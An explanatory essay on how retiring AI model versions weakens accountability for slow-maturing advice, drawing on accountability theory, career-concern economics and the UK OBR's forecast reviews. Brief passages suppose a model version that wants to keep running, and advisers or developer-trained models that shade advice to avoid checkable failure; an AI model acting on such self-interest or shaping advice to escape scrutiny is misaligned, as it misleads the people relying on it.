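# Deprecated AI model versions and accountability for advice whose effects come later

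## How AI models are retired while their advice is still being acted on

AI companies replace their models often. A model version is one trained set of weights, the learned numbers that, with the software that runs them, determine how a model responds. The company that trains a version releases it under a particular name and typically serves it for a year or two. The company then deprecates the version, which means announcing a date for its withdrawal, and recommends a successor. It retires the version on that date. Ordinary software has a similar life cycle, but people also ask language models for advice on public policy, investments and medical treatment, and some of that advice proves good or bad only after the version that gave it has been retired.

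Suppose a legislature wants to let people postpone their public pension in return for a higher monthly payment, and committee staff ask a language model how much higher the payment should be. The model recommends 7 per cent for each year of delay, citing life expectancy and the pension fund's finances, and the legislature writes that figure into law. Whether the figure is sound depends on how many people postpone and who they are. If they are mostly healthy, the fund will pay the higher rate for longer than planned. It takes about five years of payments and deaths before anyone can tell. If the fund then runs short, the committee will want to know where the figure came from, but the model version its staff consulted will probably no longer be available.

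In this invented case, the legislature is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a model to advise its staff, customers or citizens. It did not train the model and has no say in when the developer withdraws it.

### What can change under one name, and what retirement ends

The staff's file may record little more than the model's name, which is a weak record because the system behind the name can change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it serves it, for instance by altering the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name, redirects requests to another model or shuts the model down. Unless the model is shut down, the customer's software keeps calling the same name and still gets answers.

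Some model names are aliases that developers redirect to newer models. In June 2026 "chat-latest" pointed to the newest of ChatGPT's "Instant" models, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. By 7 October it pointed to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT subscribers. Google Cloud also offers aliases for its Gemini models that switch automatically to each new stable version. If a staff member wrote "chat-latest" in the pension file, only the date beside it could help anyone work out which model it pointed to. Developers also publish dated names for fixed versions, which make a much better record.

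Settings change as well. Software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), and a request can include settings for how the model should run. For years one of these was "temperature", which controls how random the output is. *Model deprecations*, a page listing withdrawals by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows that the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request containing that setting. Someone who had recorded the temperature in 2025 could not send the same request through the new version.

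Retiring a model ends access to it on a given service. Under Anthropic's definitions, a deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, while requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI uses "shutdown" to mean that a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, though a customer may be able to keep using it by arranging dedicated capacity. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines shutdown as the point at which the company has turned the model off completely.

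Other services may keep running the same version. Anthropic's dates cover the platforms it operates, while Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they run. Ku and Siddiqui (2026) point out in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* that Anthropic ended Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own services on 19 February 2026, while Google Cloud had set a later date for the same model. Whether a version is retired therefore depends on the service. Retirement also doesn't mean that the weights have been deleted. Anthropic has committed to preserving them, and where a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can keep a working copy. But weights in a developer's archive are of little use to the pension committee unless somebody will run the model and let the committee ask it questions.

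Some organisations fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own material. OpenAI retires these fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models. If the legislature had paid for a version adapted to its own pension law, it would lose access to it when OpenAI retired the general model.

### How long versions last

Siddiqui compiled a census of 22 retired model versions from three providers, and Ku and Siddiqui recomputed it from the underlying file. The median time from release to retirement was about 16.4 months, with a range of 3.9 to 40.3 months. Of the 22 versions, 17 lasted less than 24 months.

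The sample is small, and some of its dates are uncertain. The researchers checked the retirement dates against providers' documentation, but they took the release dates from the original census without establishing when customers could first call each model on each service. Some of the retirements were still only planned. Google's release notes gave 16 October 2026 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later table gave 20 October, and Google labels the dates on its deprecation list as the earliest possible. The sample also leaves out versions that are still running, which probably lowers the median in a young industry.

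None of this makes much difference for the pension rule. The 7 per cent is judged after 60 months, and the longest-lived version in the census lasted 40. The staff would also rarely consult a model on its release day, so it would have less than its full life left when the legislature votes. A version with the median life, even if consulted on its first day, would be gone for more than three and a half of the five years.

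Recent dates on developers' own pages fit the pattern:

- Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version dated September 2025, on 30 November 2026, and set 22 January 2027 for Claude Opus 4.5, dated November 2025.
- OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025.
- The two remaining fixed versions of GPT-4o on OpenAI's list, from August and November 2024, run until 14 January 2027, a little over two years.

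For its newest models, Anthropic gives only an earliest retirement date, which it describes as tentative. It says it will retire Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, "not sooner than" 22 September 2027. A legislature that consulted this model in its first week could expect it to remain available for at least about a year.

The census shows how long versions last but not who still depends on them. Medical research provides some evidence of that. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched PubMed for original research that applied a specific language model to a biomedical task. They used a model to extract model names from 61,077 abstracts, had two people check 50 of the results (accuracy averaged 96.2 per cent), and collected release and retirement dates for the 50 models that appeared most often.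 This left 8,931 paper-model pairs from 5,242 papers.

In 41.6 per cent of those pairings, the model had a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. Among pairings with a retirement date, the median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. In 256 pairings, the model was retired before the paper came out. The most striking case is Claude Sonnet 3.5, since a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

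These are research papers rather than advice that a doctor follows, but the same timing problem applies. A hospital that reads in 2026 that a model is good at sorting patients, and wants to check the claim before relying on it, may find that the model is no longer available. The study probably undercounts the papers affected by model retirements. Wolfrath and colleagues worked from abstracts alone, left out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and could not count unannounced changes to a model that kept its name. They also treated GPT-4o, which made up about 15 per cent of all pairings, as having no retirement date. That was true when they looked in July 2026, but OpenAI announced one in October. By the study's own measure, every GPT-4o paper published since the middle of January 2025 now counts as well.

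The researchers' method has the same problem. They extracted the model names with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, one of the two versions OpenAI will shut down on its own API in January 2027.

### Accountability and the problem of many hands

In the legislature's case, the fund is short and somebody ought to explain why. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, and his forums include parliaments, courts, audit offices, professional tribunals and voters.

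Bovens deliberately keeps the definition narrow, excluding mere openness, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to respond to a particular body that can judge the response. A developer that posts test results and retirement dates on its website is transparent, but it becomes accountable in this sense once a court or regulator can demand an explanation and impose consequences for a bad one. The consequences must be possible, but they need not be legal penalties, since a ruined reputation or a forced resignation also counts.

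The pension rule involves several such relationships. Voters can remove the legislators, an audit office can examine the fund, and a court might hear a claim against the developer. The model fits the role of actor poorly because, although it can produce an explanation on request, no forum can fine it or vote it out. Developers retire models that gave good advice along with those that gave bad advice, so retirement differs from dismissal, though it may look similar. Anthropic says it retires models because it needs the capacity for new ones.

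Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adapts the scheme to AI as a chain of steps. Someone delegates a task to an AI system, a forum asks for an explanation, and the system or a party responsible for it responds. Discussion follows, then judgment and perhaps a sanction. Kun adds a last step that accounts of accountability usually leave out, which is to update the AI system, because punishing past conduct is only a means to better conduct later. Retirement prevents this last step. By the time a forum has judged the 7 per cent, the version that produced it is out of service, and any correction has to go into another model.

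People can answer for advice where a model cannot, but it is hard to decide which people should. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Many people contributed to the pension rule. A staff member worded the question, and a contractor may have built the chat tool used to ask it. Engineers at the developer trained the model version, and others set its filters. The committee accepted the figure, and a majority of the chamber voted for the rule. Each of them can, with some justification, blame another.

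Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) starts from the usual test, under which a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. In the pension case, the obvious excuse is ignorance, since the staff could not see how the model reached its figure and the engineers had never heard of the pension bill. But Thompson argues that failing to foresee a particular mistake does not excuse officials if it belongs to a pattern of fault common enough that any competent official should expect it and take precautions. Language models can produce precise but badly founded numbers, and this is surely such a pattern by now, so the staff would have to explain why they passed on the 7 per cent unchecked.

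Thompson objects to blaming only the organisation. If only the legislature as a whole is responsible, then either all its members are equally to blame or all of them are excused. He sees the same problem in the work of the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which declined to judge individuals. The commission reported that agencies had failed to share information, but readers who wanted to redesign those agencies could not learn from the report which office had failed to share what. To prevent future failures, Thompson proposes that an independent inquiry separate individual errors from defects in the organisation's structure. The organisation would then appoint named overseers to watch for those defects, so that everyone knows whom to question if the oversight fails.

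Time makes the problem worse, as Bovens observed well before language models. Committee members and officials often leave before their ideas take effect or clearly fail, and he wrote of "orphaned decisions". Retiring a model adds another, more complete departure. An inquiry can still call a former staff member as a witness five years later, but it cannot summon a model version, and can question one only if the developer or another host still runs it.

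Facchini argues that buying a model from a provider creates its own many-hands problem. Accountability normally rests on the assumption that whoever has to explain a system also decides when it changes. The deployer of a bought model has to explain it even though the provider decides when it changes.

### Four questions about the same failure

Anyone investigating the pension rule would need to ask who is accountable for the advice, what evidence survives, what the successor learns from the failure, and whether the prospect of being judged influenced the model's advice. People tend to treat these as one question, but they can have quite different answers in a single case.

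Law, contract and official role determine who is accountable for a model's advice. Someone can still be accountable after a version is retired, because the developer and the legislature normally outlast it, and a company can pay compensation over a product it no longer sells. However, the parties may still dispute which of them is responsible, without access to the retired version, which would have been the best evidence.

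Ku and Siddiqui separate three kinds of evidence that a reviewer might examine: the record of a decision, the system that produced it, and the way that system behaves when someone changes the input. A saved transcript can show the model's figure of 7 per cent and the reasons given with it, but not whether the figure would have been 5 per cent if the staff had mentioned that healthy people postpone more often. To find that out, the reviewer needs the model version itself or the results of tests run while it was available. Even the transcript depends on the deployer's record-keeping. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for a feature that stored customers' reusable prompts on its servers, and told developers to move the text into their own code.

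Asking the successor instead is risky. Siddiqui gave 50 approve-or-decline cases to several models on Groq, a service that hosts other companies' models, and ran each case three times per model. Ku later paired the results according to Groq's advice on which model should replace which. Moving from Llama 3.3 70B to its recommended replacement, GPT-OSS 120B, reversed the usual decision in 19 of the 50 cases, 18 of them from approval to refusal. Repeated runs of one model on one case rarely disagreed (2 of 100 combinations in each model family), so chance variation explains little of this. The comparison is flawed because Ku made it after the fact and the two models had run under different settings, with a much higher output limit for the replacement. It doesn't show how often successors disagree with their predecessors in general, but it is enough to rule out presenting a successor's answer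 as what the old version would have said.

A customer who followed Groq's advice moved from Meta's Llama to OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and OpenAI had no particular reason to know how Llama's advice had turned out. Even within one company, before a successor can learn from the error, someone has to notice the shortfall in the pension fund, trace it to the 7 per cent, report it to the developer and persuade the developer to change how it trains its models. At the median life in the census, the third or fourth successor would be in service by then. Learning can also happen without accountability, if a developer quietly corrects a fault that no forum asked about.

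The last question is whether the prospect of later review can affect advice as it is given. Bovens holds that accountability works partly in advance, because actors who expect a forum's criticism adjust their policies to avoid it. A human actuary who knows that a committee will call her back in five years has a reason to recheck the life tables before she advises. It is less clear what could have that effect on a model version that its developer will withdraw in about sixteen months, regardless of whether the 7 per cent was right.

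## Why replacing the adviser weakens the threat of later judgment

An actuary has a practical reason to recheck her life tables. If the pension fund runs short in five years, people will think less of her work and she will find it harder to get hired. Economists call this motive career concerns. People take care now because later results will change what others believe about their ability, and those beliefs affect their future income. The motive can work without a contract or a court, but it weakens when an adviser is about to leave.

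### How later results discipline a human adviser

The economist Eugene Fama argued in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980) that managers who own little of their companies still run them reasonably well because of the labour market. A manager is like the coach of a sports team, whose pay may not change after a defeat but whose future offers depend on the team's record. Fama called this "ex post settling up", meaning that a manager who does less than he promised earns lower wages afterwards. The lower wages can come from a different employer, because other firms also look at his record.

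In one version of the argument, the manager's wage each year equals the market's best estimate, based on his past results, of what he will produce. Those results combine luck with his real productivity, which drifts over time. The market gives each year's result a weight of 1 − φ in the next year's wage, φ(1 − φ) in the wage after that, φ²(1 − φ) in the following one, and so on, where φ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when luck plays a larger part. The weights add up to 1, so over an endless career the manager's wages would eventually reflect the full amount of every result.

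Because careers end, a manager with n years left bears only 1 − φ^n of this year's result. If φ is 0.5, he bears 97 per cent of it with five years left. If φ is 0.9, because results are mostly luck, he bears 41 per cent with five years left and 96 per cent with thirty. Fama accepted that settling up can fall well short for people near the end of their careers. It can also overshoot for the young. His example was a young economist, whose reputation may gain or lose more from the quality of one article than the publisher does.

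Employers who know about the problem can pay less upfront, but Fama pointed out that lower pay doesn't produce the same behaviour as holding employees to account afterwards. Likewise, a legislature that expects careless advice can pay less for it or trust it less, but the advice will still be careless.

Bengt Holmström formally modeled career concerns in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). A worker's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the output, and neither they nor the worker knows the worker's ability. Extra effort raises output, which makes the worker look more talented. Employers work out how hard someone in that position would try and allow for it, so they aren't fooled on average. The worker has to keep trying anyway, because anyone who eased off would look less able than they are. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*,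 corrected some mathematical errors and found that the results still held qualitatively.

The motive is strongest while employers are unsure how good someone is. If ability never changes, each new result adds less to what they know, and in Holmström's model effort declines over time for that reason alone. A model version has fixed weights, so after enough testing and use, customers could know roughly how good it was, and one more bad answer would barely change its reputation.

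In *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, Gibbons and Murphy (1992) argued that employers should consider a worker's total incentive, which combines career concerns, meaning the worker's interest in reputation, with the contract's pay for performance. They concluded that contracts should tie pay to results most closely for workers near retirement, whose career concerns are weakest. They found support for this in the relation between chief executives' pay and their companies' stock-market performance.

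How someone is likely to leave also affects their incentive to perform. *The Impact of the Likelihood of Turnover on Executive Compensation* compares chief executives who might be dismissed with those who are likely to retire. The threat of dismissal gives an executive a reason to perform, so the board can rely less on performance pay than it would for an executive who is likely to retire. The study's evidence was consistent with boards considering the likelihood of dismissal when they set pay. A model version is more like the retiring executive, because developers withdraw good and bad versions alike.

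People don't always make less effort as they near the end of a job, however. Murphy and Gibbons found, in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, that spending on research and development and on advertising tended to be largest in chief executives' final years. They had expected cuts, because the executives' bonuses depended on current profits and many of the benefits of investment would arrive after they had left. Murphy and Gibbons offered several explanations. At the least, the finding is a reason not to assume that an adviser who will soon leave the job will stop caring about the organisation's future.

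Stronger contracts also require some way to measure performance before the adviser leaves. A company's board can use the share price as a rough measure every trading day, while the pension committee would have to wait about five years to judge the advice. If the committee paid the developer according to this year's results, it would be paying for how convincing the 7 per cent looked.

### When care is worth its cost

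A simple calculation shows how much replacement can weaken the motive. Suppose an adviser can take extra care over an answer, such as rechecking the life tables, at a cost c. Care lowers the chance of bad advice by D. If the advice is bad, then with probability p somebody detects the fault T years later and traces it to the adviser. The adviser then faces a sanction S, such as a fine or income lost through a damaged reputation, but suffers it only if still in service, which has probability s(T). Because a future sanction counts for less than one today, each year of delay multiplies its weight by a discount factor d.

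Let q be the chance of bad advice without extra care. The expected sanction is then q · p · S · d^T · s(T). With care, the chance falls to q − D and the expected sanction becomes (q − D) · p · S · d^T · s(T). The difference between these amounts is what the adviser saves by being careful, and care pays if the saving at least covers its cost:

**D · p · S · d^T · s(T) ≥ c**

Suppose the cost of care is 1 and other amounts are multiples of it. Care reduces the chance of bad advice by 5 percentage points (D = 0.05), the chance of detection is 0.8, and the sanction is 100. With an annual discount factor of 0.95 and a delay of five years, an adviser who is certain to be there at the end saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 × 0.95^5, or about 3.1, by taking care, which is well above the cost of 1.

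Now suppose the adviser is a model version, and versions have a median life of 16.4 months, as in Siddiqui's census. If they retire at a constant rate, half of them disappear every 16.4 months, so the chance that one lasts 60 months is 0.5^(60/16.4), or about 0.08. The expected saving falls from 3.1 to about 0.25, or a quarter of the cost of care.

| Years until the result | Chance that the version is still in service | Expected saving, lasting adviser | Expected saving, model version |
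|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 3.4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 2.4 | 0.02 |

On these figures, care stops being worthwhile for the model version when the result takes more than about two and a half years to appear, compared with 27 years for the lasting adviser. For care to be worthwhile when the result takes five years, the median life of a version would have to rise to about 37 months, or the sanction would have to be about 400 times the burden of taking care.

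These values are illustrative, not measured, and the constant retirement rate overstates how long versions last. It implies that about four of the 22 versions in the census should have lasted longer than 40.3 months, the actual maximum. No version lasted five years, and if the true value of s(5) is zero, even an enormous sanction gives the version no reason to be careful. The calculation also holds the sanction fixed, although a reputational sanction shrinks as retirement approaches because the adviser has fewer years of income left to lose.

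The developer normally outlasts its models, so it could have a motive for care that they lack. Suppose it pays for the care, is certain to exist in five years and bears a share *a* of the sanction, through compensation or lost business. Care would then save it 3.1*a*, which exceeds the cost of the care once *a* is above about 0.32. If its contract with the legislature limited its share to a fifth, the saving would be only 0.62, and the company would be better off skipping the care.

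That threshold depends heavily on what evidence survives. If nobody can question the retired version and the chance of detection falls from 0.8 to 0.3, taking care is worthwhile for the developer only if it bears at least 86 per cent of the sanction. If the chance falls below about 0.26, taking care isn't worthwhile even if the developer bears the whole sanction.

The number of customers can also have the opposite effect. A developer is unlikely to recheck life tables for one committee, but it can improve how it trains or tests a model, which affects every answer. If a thousand customers ask similar questions, one round of testing can prevent many bad answers. The effort per answer may then be tiny, and even a small share of the sanctions could justify it.

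### Whether a model responds to sanctions

The calculation assumes that the adviser minds being punished, as a human adviser minds losing money or standing. A model version has no salary to lose, and it is unclear whether it minds anything.

Some researchers have applied the theory of careers to AI anyway. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes future labour markets in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) choose jobs and build reputations. An agent can do many jobs at once by running many copies of itself. Clients judge its quality from past work, reviews and test scores, and they pay more for an agent with a good record. The agent acts to maximise its total profit, with future profit counting for less.

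In this position paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that agents want profit. They don't test whether existing models become more careful when their reputation is at stake. They also add up an agent's profit over an infinite future, which leaves out retirement. Their analysis fits a developer better than a model version, since the developer receives the income and expects to stay in business.

Later judgment could still influence advice through the developer, through training or through the model's own expectations. The first is the easiest to understand. Managers who fear lawsuits or lost customers can spend more on testing, and the resulting model may give better advice even if it doesn't expect to be judged. But the threat has to influence managers before they finish the version, and they have to know which tests would catch a bad pension rate.

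If the developer learns after five years that 7 per cent was too high, it can use the case to train its next model, but that is too late for the version that gave the advice. To make the original version careful, the developer needs an early substitute for the result, such as actuaries' grades on the model's answers during training. The model then learns to produce answers that actuaries approve of. How careful those answers are depends on whether the actuaries can tell sound work from work that only looks sound.

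A model's expectations about later judgment would matter only if it had goals that extended beyond the conversation. A version that wanted to keep running, or wanted people to trust its successors, might have something to lose in five years. Proposals to pay stored models for advice that turns out well depend on goals of this kind. A version that wanted pensioners to be well off would have a reason to be careful even if nobody judged it and it was no longer in service when the results arrived.

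Researchers could look for such expectations by asking a model the same pension question many times and mentioning an audit in five years in only some of the prompts. More careful answers to the prompts that mention the audit wouldn't be strong evidence, because people who expect auditors write carefully and models learn from what people write. Varying the model's retirement date as well would be more informative. If the model weighs its own future, the audit should have less effect when the prompt says the model will be retired after sixteen months. If it is imitating officials who worry about audits, the date should make little difference, unless it also imitates officials who are about to retire.

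Without good evidence that models weigh their future in this way, it is safer to aim sanctions at developers, which certainly have money and customers to lose.

### Reputation that belongs to the firm

The engineers who trained the version that produced the 7 per cent figure, and the executives who approved its release, may have left the developer by the time the fund runs short. The problem of the departing adviser could therefore reappear among the developer's staff. Economists have studied why people in lasting organisations sometimes behave better than their own short horizons would suggest.

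Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that people with limited careers cooperate more in an organisation that continues indefinitely than a static model predicts. Newcomers can accept hard work because later newcomers will do the same for them, and it can make sense to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, showed more generally that members can sustain almost any mutually beneficial arrangement if they stay, and overlap with one another, for long enough.

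Overlap matters because someone has to remain to reward or punish the people who are leaving. Model versions often overlap for months, but a newer version cannot reward an older one for good advice. The relevant overlap is among the developer's employees, and it may be short at a young company whose staff change jobs often.

New members also need to know what happened before they arrived. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, study people who share their predecessors' preferences but have no direct memory of earlier events, so communication between generations is important. Similarly, a successor model does not know what its predecessor told the legislature unless somebody records the advice and passes it on.

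Even well-informed newcomers may not want to accept the consequences of what their predecessors did. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000) argued in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations* that a later generation in the founders' situation must do as well as the founders did, and that existing theories failed to respect this. A generation that expects a worse deal has reason to start afresh. New managers at a developer who inherit a product with a damaged reputation could release their next model under a different name.

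A similar conflict arises in politics. Alesina and Spear, in *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition*, treated a political party as a series of candidates with limited horizons, whose interests can clash with the party's. Transfers between generations can reduce the conflict. In a company, shares that employees must hold for several years after leaving could do the same, because their value depends partly on how earlier decisions turn out.

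A firm's sale price can also give its owners a stake in the future. In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), David Kreps described a firm's name as an asset that its owners can sell when they retire. A bad record lowers the name's value, so the owners have a reason to keep the firm's promises. This works only if customers can tell whether the firm has kept its promises and there is enough future business to make the name valuable. The pension committee can't tell for five years, and by then the owners may have sold the firm.

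Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) is about groups whose members have records that outsiders can see only imperfectly. Outsiders then judge each member partly by what the rest of the group has done, so newcomers inherit the group's reputation. A committee that received bad advice from one version of a model might distrust the next version too, which would give the developer a reason to care about both versions. But a bad reputation can also persist, because new members who inherit it may have little to gain from behaving well if few people will believe they are any different.

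In *What's in a Name?* (1999), Steven Tadelis studied a market in which firms' names change hands without customers noticing. Buyers pay for a name with a good record because customers continue to trust it under its new owner. Aliases that developers redirect to newer models are similar, since a customer who uses "chat-latest" may keep trusting the name after the model behind it has changed. Dated version names make the change visible, but they also make it easier for the developer to say that it has already replaced the faulty version.

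### Advice that protects the adviser

Even if each version fully inherited its predecessor's reputation, the advice wouldn't always improve. An adviser who fears being wrong has a reason to avoid recommendations that can be proved wrong. In *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions* (2016), Philippe Aghion and Matthew Jackson study leaders who may avoid a risky choice because a bad result would make them look incompetent. They examine how rules on dismissal, tenure and term limits could encourage leaders to take worthwhile risks.

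Experts who only give advice can have the same fear. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* by Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), an expert recommends either a safe option or a risky one. Clients always follow safe advice, and they are more likely to follow risky advice from an expert with a good reputation. They learn something about the expert's ability only if they take the risk. In the pension case, the safe advice would be to keep the current rules. Nobody would then find out whether the new scheme would have worked, so the adviser's reputation would be secure.

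The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success reaches a threshold. If success would improve the expert's position by G and failure would worsen it by L, the threshold is L/(G + L), assuming no separate bonus for success. If G and L are equal, the expert needs a 50 per cent chance of success. A famous expert might have less to gain and more to lose. If G is 0.5 and L is 2, the threshold is 80 per cent, and the expert will advise against many reforms that would probably succeed.

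The result depends on how beliefs change. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that as an expert's reputation rises, the penalty for failure grows enough to outweigh any increase in the reward for success. They also construct cases where this assumption fails and well-regarded experts take more risks.

Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2026), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, found that protecting an adviser after a failure is a cheaper way to encourage bold advice than paying a bonus for success. Suppose an organisation wants its adviser to recommend any project with at least a 50 per cent chance of success, and the recommended projects succeed 70 per cent of the time on average. To persuade an adviser whose project has exactly a 50 per cent chance, a success bonus and a failure payment would have to be the same size. But the organisation would pay the bonus on 70 per cent of projects, many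 of which the adviser would have recommended anyway, and the failure payment on only 30 per cent.

The organisation could protect the adviser without offering money, either by promising not to demote them over a failure or by judging the advice on whether it was defensible at the time. Judging a retired model's advice this way would require a good record of the question, the answer and the information then available.

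Advisers who fear for their reputation can also give less precise advice. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) considers an expert who can recommend an action outright or specify the condition under which to take it. The condition is useful only if the expert is competent, so including it gives the client a way to discover incompetence. The model that advised the pension committee could have recommended 7 per cent if the people who postponed had average health, and 5 per cent if they were mostly healthy. This advice would have been better and would have given the committee more to check.

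In one of Davies's examples, the conditional advice is right 60 per cent of the time and the simple advice 50 per cent. The expert still leaves out the condition if the greatest possible payoff from reputation is more than about 3.07 times the payoff from being right today. Davies also calculates that ten future rounds of advice, with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, can be worth 7.62 times as much as today's round. Together, these figures mean that an expert with three or fewer rounds to come includes the condition, and so gives better advice than an expert with ten, who leaves it out.

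The distortion also disappears if the expert is certain whether they will be rehired. Davies considers a client who will rehire the expert only if the expert seems competent enough. The client can get the fuller advice by guaranteeing to rehire the expert or by guaranteeing not to. A retirement date that the developer will keep regardless of results resembles the guarantee not to rehire.

Advisers who are not replaced have other ways of avoiding judgment. In *Endogenous Vindication* by Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026), clients put more effort into a project when doing so becomes easier. Poor execution is then harder to blame if the project fails, and an expert who dislikes uncertainty about future income may stop recommending projects altogether. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that this can happen under some conditions, without claiming that it usually does.

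*Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) describes an adviser who outlasts a series of workers. Each worker can learn a standard procedure by watching the previous one use it, and using the procedure shows whether the adviser's warnings were right. After a result improves her reputation, the adviser withholds the next project, so the incoming worker doesn't see the procedure in use. That worker later finds it easier to follow the warning than to test it. The example is invented, but it shows how a long-serving adviser can benefit when the people she advises don't know what their predecessors knew.

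A model version that will be gone in sixteen months has little to gain from these manoeuvres. Its advice improves as a result only if it has some other reason to get the answer right. In the model by Lukyanov and colleagues, the adviser shares the organisation's interest in a project's success, so without career concerns the two agree on which projects to approve. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, reputation can be the expert's only motive. A smaller chance of being around for the result then reduces the expected gain and loss in reputation by the same proportion, so the expert remains as cautious as before.

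The developer is in the same position as the long-serving adviser. If it bears enough of the sanction to make care worthwhile, it also has a reason to train models that recommend the usual rate, leave out the condition about healthy people or send the committee to an actuary. The developer may have to explain why the pension fund ran short after the committee followed a model's advice, but it probably won't have to explain why a model talked the committee out of a good reform.

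## How public forecasting offices answer for superseded forecasts

Many countries have a public forecasting office that gives the legislature predictions of economic growth, tax revenue and government spending. Some of these offices later check their predictions against what happened. An office is still there when the results arrive, which seems to give it an advantage over an AI adviser, but its economists change jobs, its chairs resign, and it replaces its forecasting models too. After those changes, it can answer for an old forecast only if it still has a duty to review the forecast, the records and money to do so, and a forum to report to.

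### A duty that belongs to the office

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts of the economy and the public finances. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires it to prepare forecasts at least twice each financial year. At least once a year, it must also assess the accuracy of forecasts "previously prepared by it". Because the Act makes the OBR a legal body in its own right, this duty covers the work of economists who have since left.

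The office must publish each assessment and lay it before Parliament. It can require government departments to provide the information it reasonably needs, and officials to explain it. The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, can issue guidance on timing but cannot dictate the office's forecasting methods. Under a schedule to the Act, the finance minister appoints the chair and two other members, but only with the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. That committee is a forum in Bovens's sense because it can question the people who run the office and reject new appointees.

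The Office for Budget Responsibility had to review its old forecasts in 2026 even though it had no chair. It noted in its annual report for 2025–26 that the Treasury was still recruiting one. Two members, David Miles and Tom Josephs, signed that year's evaluation, which went back to projections from July 2020.

### One forecast, from publication to evaluation

In March 2023 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast that the government would borrow £85 billion in the 2024–25 financial year. The government borrowed £152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) explained the gap in June 2026, 39 months after the forecast. The longest-lived model version in Siddiqui's census remained in service for slightly longer than that.

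The office sorts such gaps into four parts. "Policy changes" are measures that ministers announced after the forecast, valued at the cost the office expected at the time. "Economic factors" cover surprises in variables such as wages, inflation and interest rates. "Classification changes" occur when statisticians move an item into or out of the public sector, or the Treasury moves it between budgets. The rest is a "fiscal forecasting difference", which can come from a poor model, a poor judgment or a policy that cost more than expected.

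The evaluation gives these amounts separately for spending and tax receipts. Subtracting the change in receipts from the change in spending shows how much each part added to borrowing:

| Reason for the difference | Spending (£bn) | Receipts (£bn) | Borrowing (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic factors | +40 | +68 | −28 |
| Policy changes | +32 | −22 | +53 |
| Classification changes | +1 | −1 | +2 |
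| Fiscal forecasting differences | +29 | −10 | +39 |
| Total | +101 | +35 | +66 |

Rounding accounts for the small discrepancies. The combined figures give a different impression from the report's summary, which attributes the fiscal differences largely to the 2022 energy price shock and the government's response. Unexpected inflation and wage growth raised spending, but they raised tax receipts by more, so economic surprises reduced borrowing by £28 billion overall. Later policy decisions and forecasting differences more than account for the gap.

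The energy shock may still have contributed indirectly. Inflation had eroded departments' budgets, which the government had fixed in cash, and ministers later increased them. The £39 billion was not all the forecasters' fault, because much of it came from local government spending and accounting adjustments, and statisticians later made large revisions to the local government figures. The split is also approximate. Where the OBR couldn't calculate how the economy affected a particular tax, it assumed that receipts would grow by 1.1 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth in the cash value of the economy.

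Revisions to older statistics can reverse the apparent direction of a forecast error. The March 2023 forecast put public debt at 102.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). The outcome was 93.2 per cent, although the government owed £22 billion more in cash than forecast. The percentage was lower because statisticians had raised their estimates of GDP for earlier years. Judged by that percentage alone, the forecast looks too pessimistic, but the borrowing figures show that it was much too optimistic.

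A forecast can also look good because its errors cancel, so judging forecasters on borrowing alone can reward luck. In July 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, the office's central scenario put borrowing in 2024–25 at £116 billion. That was closer to the final £152 billion than the March 2024 forecast of £87 billion. But the 2020 scenario had underestimated spending by £216 billion and receipts by £180 billion.

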